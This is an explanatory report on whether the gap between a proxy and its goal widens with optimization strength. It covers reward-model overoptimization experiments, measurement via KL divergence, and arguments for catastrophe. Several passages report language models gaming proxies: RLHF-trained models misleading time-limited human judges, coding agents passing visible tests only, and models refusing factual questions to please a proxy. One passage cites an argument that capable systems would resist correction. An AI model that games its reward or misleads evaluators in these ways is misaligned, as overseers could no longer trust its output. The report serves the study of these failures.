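# Whether the gap between a proxy and its goal grows with optimization power

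## What the claim says, and the forms divergence can take

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and try to raise because they cannot easily measure their goal. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn arithmetic cannot observe learning directly, so it sets an exam and tries to raise the marks. Learning is the goal, the mark is the proxy, and whatever the school does to raise marks is optimization, whether that means admitting the pupils who score best, drilling the ones it has, or rewriting the timetable. Depending on the field, people measure the strength of optimization by the number of outputs sampled, training steps taken, or generations bred, by the size of a bonus, or by KL divergence, a measure of how far an optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the original one.

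Goodhart's law holds that a proxy stops being a reliable guide to its goal once people optimize the proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy and expected statistical regularities to collapse when policymakers put pressure on them. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes it especially critical for AI. Many arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic depend on the stronger assumption that harder optimization always moves a proxy further from its goal.

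### Four claims

That assumption often stands in for four different claims:

1. The gap grows. The gap is the gain in the proxy minus the gain in the goal since optimization began, on a common scale.
2. The goal passes a turning point, a strength of optimization beyond which it falls while the proxy still rises. Marks go on climbing, but drilling now takes up the hours in which pupils used to learn.
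3. The goal ends in net loss, below where it stood before anyone optimized anything.
4. The loss is catastrophic.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. When a school's marks have risen faster than its pupils' learning, the pupils may still be learning more than they did before. Even after their learning starts to fall, it may remain above its original level.

The gap is monotone if it widens at every step of optimization, and saturating if it levels off. The loss is bounded if it cannot exceed some fixed amount, however strong the optimization. A gap can widen forever while the loss stays bounded, or while there is no loss at all. It can also keep widening after the goal plateaus, as when marks keep rising after learning has stopped improving.

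### A worked model

Let the proxy equal the goal plus an error, and let goal and error be independent of each other, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The optimizer uses best-of-n: it draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this situation. The expected goal rises with the proxy in the proportion

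Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

which is one half when the variances are equal. The highest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the winner's proxy score is about 2.18, of which 1.09 is goal and 1.09 is error. Best-of-1,000 gives a goal gain of about 2.29 and a gap of the same size. The gap has more than doubled and will go on growing, yet the goal has never fallen. Gao and his co-authors draw the general conclusion that if this effect is the only one at work, the goal must always rise with the proxy.

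With a fault added to the example, one output in 10,000 has a defect that adds 20 to its proxy score and nothing to the goal, as if a marking machine misread an occasional exam script and gave it an absurdly high mark.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that at least one has the fault | Goal gain in the model without faults | Goal gain with faults | Gap with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.1 |
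| 100 | 1% | 1.77 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 2.08 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | 1.13 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 3.10 | 1.06 | 21.1 |

Up to n = 100, the goal rises almost exactly as it does in the fault-free model. It peaks near n = 1,000 and then falls. At n = 100,000, a typical batch contains about ten faulty outputs, and the 20 extra points rank all of them above every other output, so the optimizer is in effect choosing the best of ten. The goal gain is then about 1.1, compared with 3.1 in the fault-free model.

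Even so, there is no net loss. The goal stops falling near n = 30,000, still about 0.65 above its starting value, and then rises again because there are enough faulty outputs for selection among them to favor the better ones. If the fault also lowered the goal by 5, the goal at n = 100,000 would be about 3.9 below its starting value, and the net loss could never exceed 5. The size of any loss depends on how the faulty outputs affect the goal, which can't be determined from the proxy scores.

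### Which tail is heavier

The rare fault is a crude version of what statisticians call a heavy tail. The tail of a distribution is its stretch of extreme values. The normal distribution has a light tail, so very large values are so rare that they hardly ever matter. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, so a single enormous value is always a real possibility. In general, when the goal and the error are independent, an enormous proxy score under extreme selection comes from whichever of the two has the heavier tail. Selection keeps finding real quality if the goal has the heavier tail, but if the error does, selection finds mostly error and the goal's value falls back towards its ordinary average.

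Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of both halves. They keep only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal value returns to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value keeps rising. They use "catastrophic" for the first outcome, in which the whole gain disappears. In this report's terms, that is a turning point without net loss.

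*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes several shapes between these extremes. Its examples use a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the goal improves and then levels off while the proxy keeps rising. With a power-law error, which has a much heavier tail, the goal improves at first, then falls back to its unoptimized average.

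The fall occurs because, under a power law, errors that exceed a high level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Candidates with a low goal value need a larger error to pass the selection threshold, so those that do pass tend to overshoot it by more. Among the candidates that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to those with lower goal values.

The point at which selection becomes harmful varies widely. For the heavier-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb based on the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But when the goal also has a power-law tail, selection in one of their examples becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million, so an experimenter who drew a million outputs would have seen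 no sign of harm. They also computed a case with a log-normal error in which the goal rises, falls and rises again, much as in the rare-fault model, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors.

The correlation between proxy and goal can collapse without the goal falling. In the all-normal model, the correlation among the top-scoring outputs shrinks towards zero while the goal still rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this combination benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. By Strathern's wording, the measure has ceased to be a good one, but of the four claims above, only the claim that the gap grows holds here.

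The tail result assumes that goal and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models, the trained networks that score outputs as a stand-in for human judgement, seem to violate this assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the outcome stays benign even if the two are correlated. They also consider a goal that averages 1 and cannot go below 0, paired with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In that case the expected goal falls from 1 to its minimum of 0. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

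In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. He finds that the spurious part can come to dominate as optimization gets more aggressive, depending on how the feature varies with quality. If the two are unrelated, his formula still tilts the outputs towards quality.

In theory, the loss can also be unbounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail the worse the goal is. Extreme selection then favours the levels with the heaviest tails, and the expected goal falls towards minus infinity. This result requires a goal that can be arbitrarily bad and errors whose tails are heaviest among the worst outcomes. Both conditions are conceivable, but a proxy can be imperfect without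 either of them holding.

In a small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a designer picks a content-recommendation algorithm by its estimated user satisfaction, but the estimate understates how strongly past recommendations shape what a user asks for next. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the candidate with the best proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They call the example only suggestive, which is fair for a model with one user and one adjustable number, but it shows that a high overall correlation guarantees little about the candidates with the highest proxy scores.

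Whether the errors of real proxies are light-tailed or heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and there is some evidence for reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found that they were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and future reward models may differ.

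### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Tails describe how large the errors are. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by how they come about:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, as in the all-normal model.
- Extremal: optimization reaches conditions in which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes and thereby breaks the link, like a teacher who raises marks by altering them.
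- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the regressional effect is unavoidable for any inexact measure. When errors are normally distributed, it is also the mildest effect, because the goal keeps rising as the gap widens. A goal that starts to fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues measured such falls in language models and attribute them mainly to the extremal effect. They expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can. A smooth trend among weak optimizers may therefore omit the kind of divergence that matters most for strong ones.

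### The argument for catastrophe

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that what a system optimizes differs from what its developers want. Developers cannot write down human preferences exactly, and training does not fully achieve even the objective they do write down, because models are limited, data is finite and search is imperfect. The paper argues that under strong optimization, harm to the intended goal is a plausible default. Nobody can tell in advance where that harm will begin, because doing so would require a formal statement of the goal, which developers cannot give. Capable autonomous systems would also come to resist correction, since human control rules out some actions that score well. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

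The most contestable step is assuming harm by default when the tails are unknown. Maier and colleagues reason that a proxy for something as complex as human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and that the error can grow along any of them. This is a reason to worry, but the theorems behind it cover particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge, and not knowing the shape of the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy. The roughly normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found are weak evidence against a heavy tail.

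The general form of the argument has five premises. Studies can test some of them by varying the strength of optimization and measuring the goal separately.

1. The objectives that people give to optimizers are proxies. Such studies take this for granted, since each begins with a proxy that differs from its goal.
2. The gap grows with optimization. This they test directly, over the range of strengths that someone has tried.
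3. Far stronger optimizers are coming. This is a forecast about technology, and no past case can test it.
4. The loss has no tolerable ceiling. They test this in part. They can show whether the goal turned, ended in net loss or levelled off within the measured range, but a floor that held under weak optimization may give way under strong.
5. Nobody corrects the proxy in time. This too they test in part, wherever people noticed the divergence and changed the measure. An exam or a breeding programme does not resist being changed, however, so such cases cannot show what happens when the optimizer does.

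## How optimization strength and the true goal are measured

To find out whether a goal falls while its proxy rises, a researcher needs to measure how strongly the proxy has been optimized and how well the goal is met, at several levels of optimization. A poor measure of optimization strength misplaces the point where the goal starts to fall, and a poor measure of the goal can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is, or hide it.

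The size of the gap also depends on the proxy's units and zero point, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores of every reward model so that the unoptimized language model averaged zero, then rescaled them. Shifting the scores removes any error present before optimization, so a constant error, like a marker giving every exam script ten marks too many, doesn't count as divergence.

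### KL divergence

Studies of language models often measure strength by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If P is the distribution of a model's outputs after optimization and Q the distribution before, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. In words: take each output that the optimized model produces, work out how many times more likely optimization has made it, and average the logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose optimization confines a model to the outputs that used to be its top 1% by proxy score. Each of them is now 100 times as likely as before, so the KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

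For best-of-n, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, according to where its proxy score falls among the model's ordinary outputs. The winner of n draws is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to have rank u as a single draw is. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over all winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, and 20 nats would take more than a billion. In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI therefore describes best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

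KL also limits how much selection can raise the average score when scores are normally distributed. A proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) implies that the increase is at most √(2K) standard deviations at a KL of K nats. For best-of-1,000, which has a KL of 5.9 nats, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations and the actual increase is 3.2. This is a good reason to plot scores against the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues do.

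*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best-of-n formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. No matter how many draws it takes, the optimizer can at most return the better output every time, which doubles that output's probability. So the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

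The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, as with long free-form answers. It is less reliable for questions with one obvious short answer. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at about n = 20. Some published best-of-n curves therefore overstate the KL, and any turning point on them occurred at a lower KL than the axis shows.

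### Why KL cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in steps to make outputs with high proxy scores more likely. Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward model's score and to lower it again. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. So if the gold score peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n and at 20 under reinforcement learning, the higher figure doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.

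A model can also move a long way without changing its proxy or goal score. If it used to open one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly" and now opens every answer that way, it has moved at least 6.9 nats, but both scores may be the same as before. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found was extremely improbable as ordinary output. They calculated that a model that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would be about 13 nats from its starting point, with a proxy gain of less than 0.03.

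In theory, strong optimization can also produce only a small KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores. If the heavy tail comes from error, performance on the true goal does not improve.

For systems that act in many steps, the usual KL compares only the actions they choose, not where those actions lead. A car that steers slightly differently for one second may leave the road, even though its actions have barely changed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose comparing the states a system reaches as well as the actions it takes. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm. In their experiments, penalizing this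 quantity during training protected the true reward better than the usual KL penalty did.

Wahi shows that if the proxy's error can vary over a range M, the gap cannot grow by more than M√(KL/2). At 2 nats, which best-of-20 already reaches, this bound equals the whole range and so rules nothing out. Even below 2 nats, a model with a higher KL can have a smaller gap than one with a lower KL. In Wahi's example with three outputs, moving a model 0.28 nats away from an overrated output shrinks the gap, while moving it only 0.013 nats towards that output widens it. Optimizing the proxy would not produce the larger move, because that move lowers the proxy, but the example shows that KL alone does not determine the gap.

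### Other units of strength

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget (draws, search steps or edits) | How much the searcher tried | How good the searcher is, and whether extra tries still turn up anything new |
| Training steps | Updates to the model | The size of each update |
| KL divergence | How far the outputs have moved | Whether the movement had anything to do with either score |
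| Proxy score reached | How far the proxy has risen | Optimization that continues after the proxy has reached its maximum |
| Regularization strength | The penalty for leaving the original behaviour | How far the system moved in spite of the penalty |

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score reached than against KL, although reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap and peaked at a higher gold score. However, the proxy score is a poor unit of optimization when the proxy has a maximum. Once a coding agent passes every visible test, for example, its score stays the same however long it keeps searching.

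Regularization strength is an inverse measure of optimization strength, because a weaker penalty allows stronger optimization. It also depends on the scale of the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At the same KL, runs with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably better gold scores, so the gap between the two was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

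Counting edits to a prompt is an even riskier way to measure optimization strength. One line of instructions can transform a model's behaviour, as Wahi notes, while a long addition may do almost nothing.

### Four meanings of "more optimization"

People use the phrase for four different changes, which the school that wants higher marks can illustrate:

- More search by the same searcher: the head teacher tries 50 timetables instead of five.
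- A more capable searcher: the school hires a cleverer head teacher.
- A wider set of possible actions: the school gains the right to choose its pupils, or to mark its own exams.
- A larger reward for success: the ministry doubles the bonus for good results.

Only adding timetables changes the amount of search without changing anything else. A cleverer head teacher may find more ways to raise marks without improving learning, but may also be better at getting pupils to learn. The same is true of AI models, so comparing a weak model with a strong one mixes skill at exploiting the proxy with skill at the real task.

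In *SpecBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps for stronger models because those models passed more of the hidden tests. Comparing models doesn't show what happens when one model optimizes harder. That requires keeping the model fixed and varying the search, which Zhao and colleagues also did. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same reward model. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gaps were almost equal and both models peaked at almost the same KL. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule.

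New actions can matter more than any amount of search. An AI system's score may jump just because the system gained access to a folder containing the answer key, for example. Wahi therefore asks experimenters to hold tools and permitted actions fixed or report the change. Adding options never lowers the largest possible gap between the proxy and the goal, because the old options remain, but the optimizer may not find the option with the largest gap.

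Restricting a search to a narrow family of distributions does not guarantee safety. In Wahi's five-output model, the goal value starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, best-of-n lowered the goal value towards 0.10, while the restricted search raised it to 0.60. When the proxy overrated a common output instead, the restricted search lowered the goal value to 0.04.

People decide how much effort and risk a bonus is worth based on its size, but the size of a reward may have no effect on a training algorithm. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used a common method that compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the result, so evidence about larger bonuses cannot be used as evidence about longer training.

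### What stands in for the goal

Every measure of the goal is imperfect. If a measure shares the proxy's errors, the measured gap is too small, because exploiting those errors raises both scores. Errors the proxy doesn't share can make the measured gap too large.

Gold reward models make it practical to score every point on a curve. Gao and colleagues used one to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies on those labels, so the proxies learn the gold model's mistakes too. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies will as well, and longer answers will count as progress towards the goal. Shared mistakes like this make the measured gap smaller than the gap between the proxy and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up cannot capture this source of error. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their proxies from different model families,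 Llama and Qwen. That should reduce the errors that models share because they come from the same family, but the proxies still learn from the gold model's labels.

Human judges are closer to the goal, but a proxy built to imitate them also inherits their weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and compared judges' verdicts with known correct answers. The judges had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. Training raised their approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. In one of the passage experiments, the judges accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% after.

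A study that treated approval as the goal would have reported an improvement here and missed most of the gap. For the programs, the proxy was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. It agreed with the judges almost as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), so it shared much of their weakness. Slower judgement may have less of this problem. The correct answers about the passages also came from people, but they worked in groups without a time limit.

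Hidden tests usually come from the same specification as the visible ones, so both miss any requirement it omits, which makes the measured gap too small. It can also be too large if the hidden tests are harder. In SpecBench, the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests combine them, so an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, arguing that a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

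An exact checker compares answers with known solutions, so it has little in common with a proxy that scores style, but it can still exaggerate a drop in performance. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, then checked its yes-or-no answers to legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because answers were missing. The model's responses had grown so long that the length limit cut off the final line, where the answer belonged, and the share of responses in the required format dropped from 90% to 11%.

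When the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. This is weak evidence that the model kept its ability, because the 66% is based on about 35 answers and a smaller test found the opposite. The checker overstated the loss of ability, though getting no answer is still a loss for a client. Checkers can also overstate ability, because a faulty program may pass every test in a suite.

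New test questions can expose a system that has memorized the old ones. Wahi distinguishes new questions from new evaluators. In a production system he describes, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23% to 80% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while precision at finding defects did not change. New questions marked by the same judge would probably have shown the same false improvement, making the gap look too small. Harder questions make the gap look too large, but testing the unoptimized system on them too shows how much of the drop in score is due to difficulty.

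### Questions to ask of a reported curve

- What is the unit of strength, and would the turning point move under another unit?
- Did the same searcher produce every point, with the same tools and the same rewards?
- How good was the system before optimization? A poor starting point leaves little room for a net loss.
- Which errors could the measure of the goal share with the proxy?
- Did the goal fall because the work got worse, or because the checker could no longer read the answers?
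- Did anyone use the measure of the goal to decide when to stop or which version to keep? If so, it has become a second proxy.
- Where does the measured range end, and is there any evidence about what happens beyond it?

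## Reward models: how true quality changes as optimization increases

Developers who tune a language model with human feedback first ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then optimize the language model's answers for high scores, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The score is the proxy, and the goal is whatever the people who made the comparisons wanted from an answer.

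In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human judges because collecting their judgements for every point on a curve would have been too expensive.

### The experiment and its two laws

Gao and colleagues took their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They recorded which answer the gold model scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores as KL grew. The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

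The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas describe the gold curve. Let d be the square root of KL, and R the gain in gold score since the start:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and may differ between proxies. Roughly, a measures how fast optimization improves the goal at first, and b measures how quickly the improvement wears off.

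The turning point is where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the slope is a − 2b·d and the turning point is

d = a/(2b).

The gain returns to zero at d = a/b. This is twice the d at which the gain peaks, and four times the KL, because KL is the square of d.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The turning point is therefore

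d = exp(a/b − 1).

The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b). This is e times the value of d at the turning point, and about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

So a and b fix where a curve turns and how high it gets, but its shape relative to the turning point is the same for every proxy:

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the turning point | Share of the peak gain left, best-of-n | Share left, reinforcement learning |
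|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. A developer who optimizes to twice the KL at the peak loses less than a fifth of the gain, and may not notice the decline at all if the data are noisy.

Under best-of-n, a net loss may take too many draws to reach in practice. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws, the formula gives no net loss before 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. With a worse proxy, where the gold score peaks at 1 nat after about six draws, the whole gain is gone by about 150 draws. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since its KL keeps growing as training continues.

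Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but at larger distances it grew roughly in proportion to d. If it grows as p·d, the gap under best-of-n is (p − a)d + b·d². If p is at least a, the gap widens at an increasing rate as d grows, even while true quality is still improving.

### What supports the laws

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying several shapes, not by deriving them from a theory, so the best evidence for the formulas comes from data they didn't use to choose them. For best-of-n, they chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

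This prediction was made in advance, but it reached only 30% further in d, the variable the formula uses. Sixty times as many draws raised KL from about 6 nats to 10, and d from 2.4 to 3.2.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing the later data. It also implies an infinite slope near the start of training. A variant with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but was substantially worse at predicting results at higher KL.

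Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For one test question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" with ten draws, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 draws it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 draws it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

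Gao and colleagues also connect the two constants to the kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the regressional effect, and attribute b mostly to the extremal effect. As an example of the extremal effect, suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train the proxy. The proxy then rewards length without limit, and optimization produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons, so long that extra words no longer help.

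The reading is plausible but indirect, since no run isolated one effect from the other. It does fit with b shrinking smoothly as the reward models got larger. (The amount of comparison data matters as well, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law for how the peak grows with it.)

Gao and colleagues had expected a larger language model to exploit a proxy faster, but their 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter models did so at similar rates. A second pair of runs with a larger proxy gave similar results. To explain this, they suggest that tuning selects among things a model could already write, so a larger model provides better outputs to choose from but doesn't increase the selection pressure.

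They found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. In later work, a curve that levels off under a KL penalty may therefore come from a model that has stopped changing, in which case it gives little evidence about what further optimization would do.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The change in an answer's probability then serves as an implicit reward.

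Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its starting point. Their measure of the goal was the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-written ones in the dataset.

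This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased under all three methods. Models with a loose constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Correcting for summary length did not remove the decline.

The exception was the largest model trained with IPO, whose quality declined little or not at all. The smallest model's quality began to decline almost at once. In these methods, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger network is a better reward model as well as a larger policy. These results therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size.

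Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fits about equally well. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which of the two formulas is right, and the formulas predict different points at which the gain returns to zero. Neither can hold indefinitely here, because both eventually give win rates below zero.

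Because these methods have no separate proxy score, Rafailov and colleagues measured a turning point in quality rather than a gap between proxy and goal. The closest equivalent to a proxy score is the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers, which had little or no relation to summary quality under DPO and SLiC.

### Newer models and other kinds of reward

**Where the goal score fell.** A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used these reward models to train Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, stood in for the goal. It rated the stories every ten training steps for about 460 steps. The ratings use the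 Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points, as in chess.

Policies ended on average 130 points below their peak rating under judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. In one run with a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the rating fell from 803 to 501. The average loss was 60 points under judges that gave only a verdict. Some of that loss is an artefact, because the peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings, and even a flat curve would seem to drop from it.

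Several runs had no clear turning point. The four best runs with verdict-only judges peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or close to the end of the measured range. Weakening the penalty for leaving the original behaviour from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122, so looser constraints were still improving the goal score in that series.

Raychev and colleagues also found that larger policies peaked earlier, a pattern that Gao and colleagues looked for but did not find. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. But these peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger model may cover more KL per step, in which case the two findings are compatible.

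In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues found that true quality mostly stopped rising but did not fall much. They trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models by reinforcement learning against proxies from both families, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold score. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the proxy's later gain widened the gap. In all four combinations of policy and proxy, the gold score fell from its peak by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

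Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in true quality to their KL penalty. The proxy score was still rising, so the models had not stopped changing. An exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty gives their explanation weak support. It lost 0.067 standard deviations of true quality, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties, but this is a single run and a small loss.

On ordinary prompts, there was no net loss for the Qwen models trained against a Qwen proxy. Judges from a different model family, Gemma 4, preferred these models' final answers to their original ones about 67% of the time. But neither proxy could check facts, and the Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that looked diligent. Llama models trained against it left 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead, and their share of correct answers fell from 35%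 to 2%. The average score plateaued even though one part of the goal was almost entirely lost.

Whether true quality plateaus can depend on how it is measured. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model lost most of its accuracy, but a second score they logged during training stayed flat near zero while the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. This score gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The untrained model was right about half the time, so its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and a model that gives no answer also scores zero.

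*APLOT* (2025) tests a new way of training reward models, using best-of-n on two Qwen2.5 models and a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With the new reward model, the gold score rose steadily over the whole KL range tested, with no turning point. However, best-of-n covers only a few nats, so the score could still fall at higher KL, and the result comes from the method's developers.

### Whether a turning point is inevitable

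The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls an eventual decline in true quality "a structural guarantee" of optimizing a flawed score. The plateaus and steady rises above don't support this claim, at least within the ranges researchers have measured. The all-normal model is also a theoretical counterexample.

A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that the true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it therefore allows cases where the true reward never falls.

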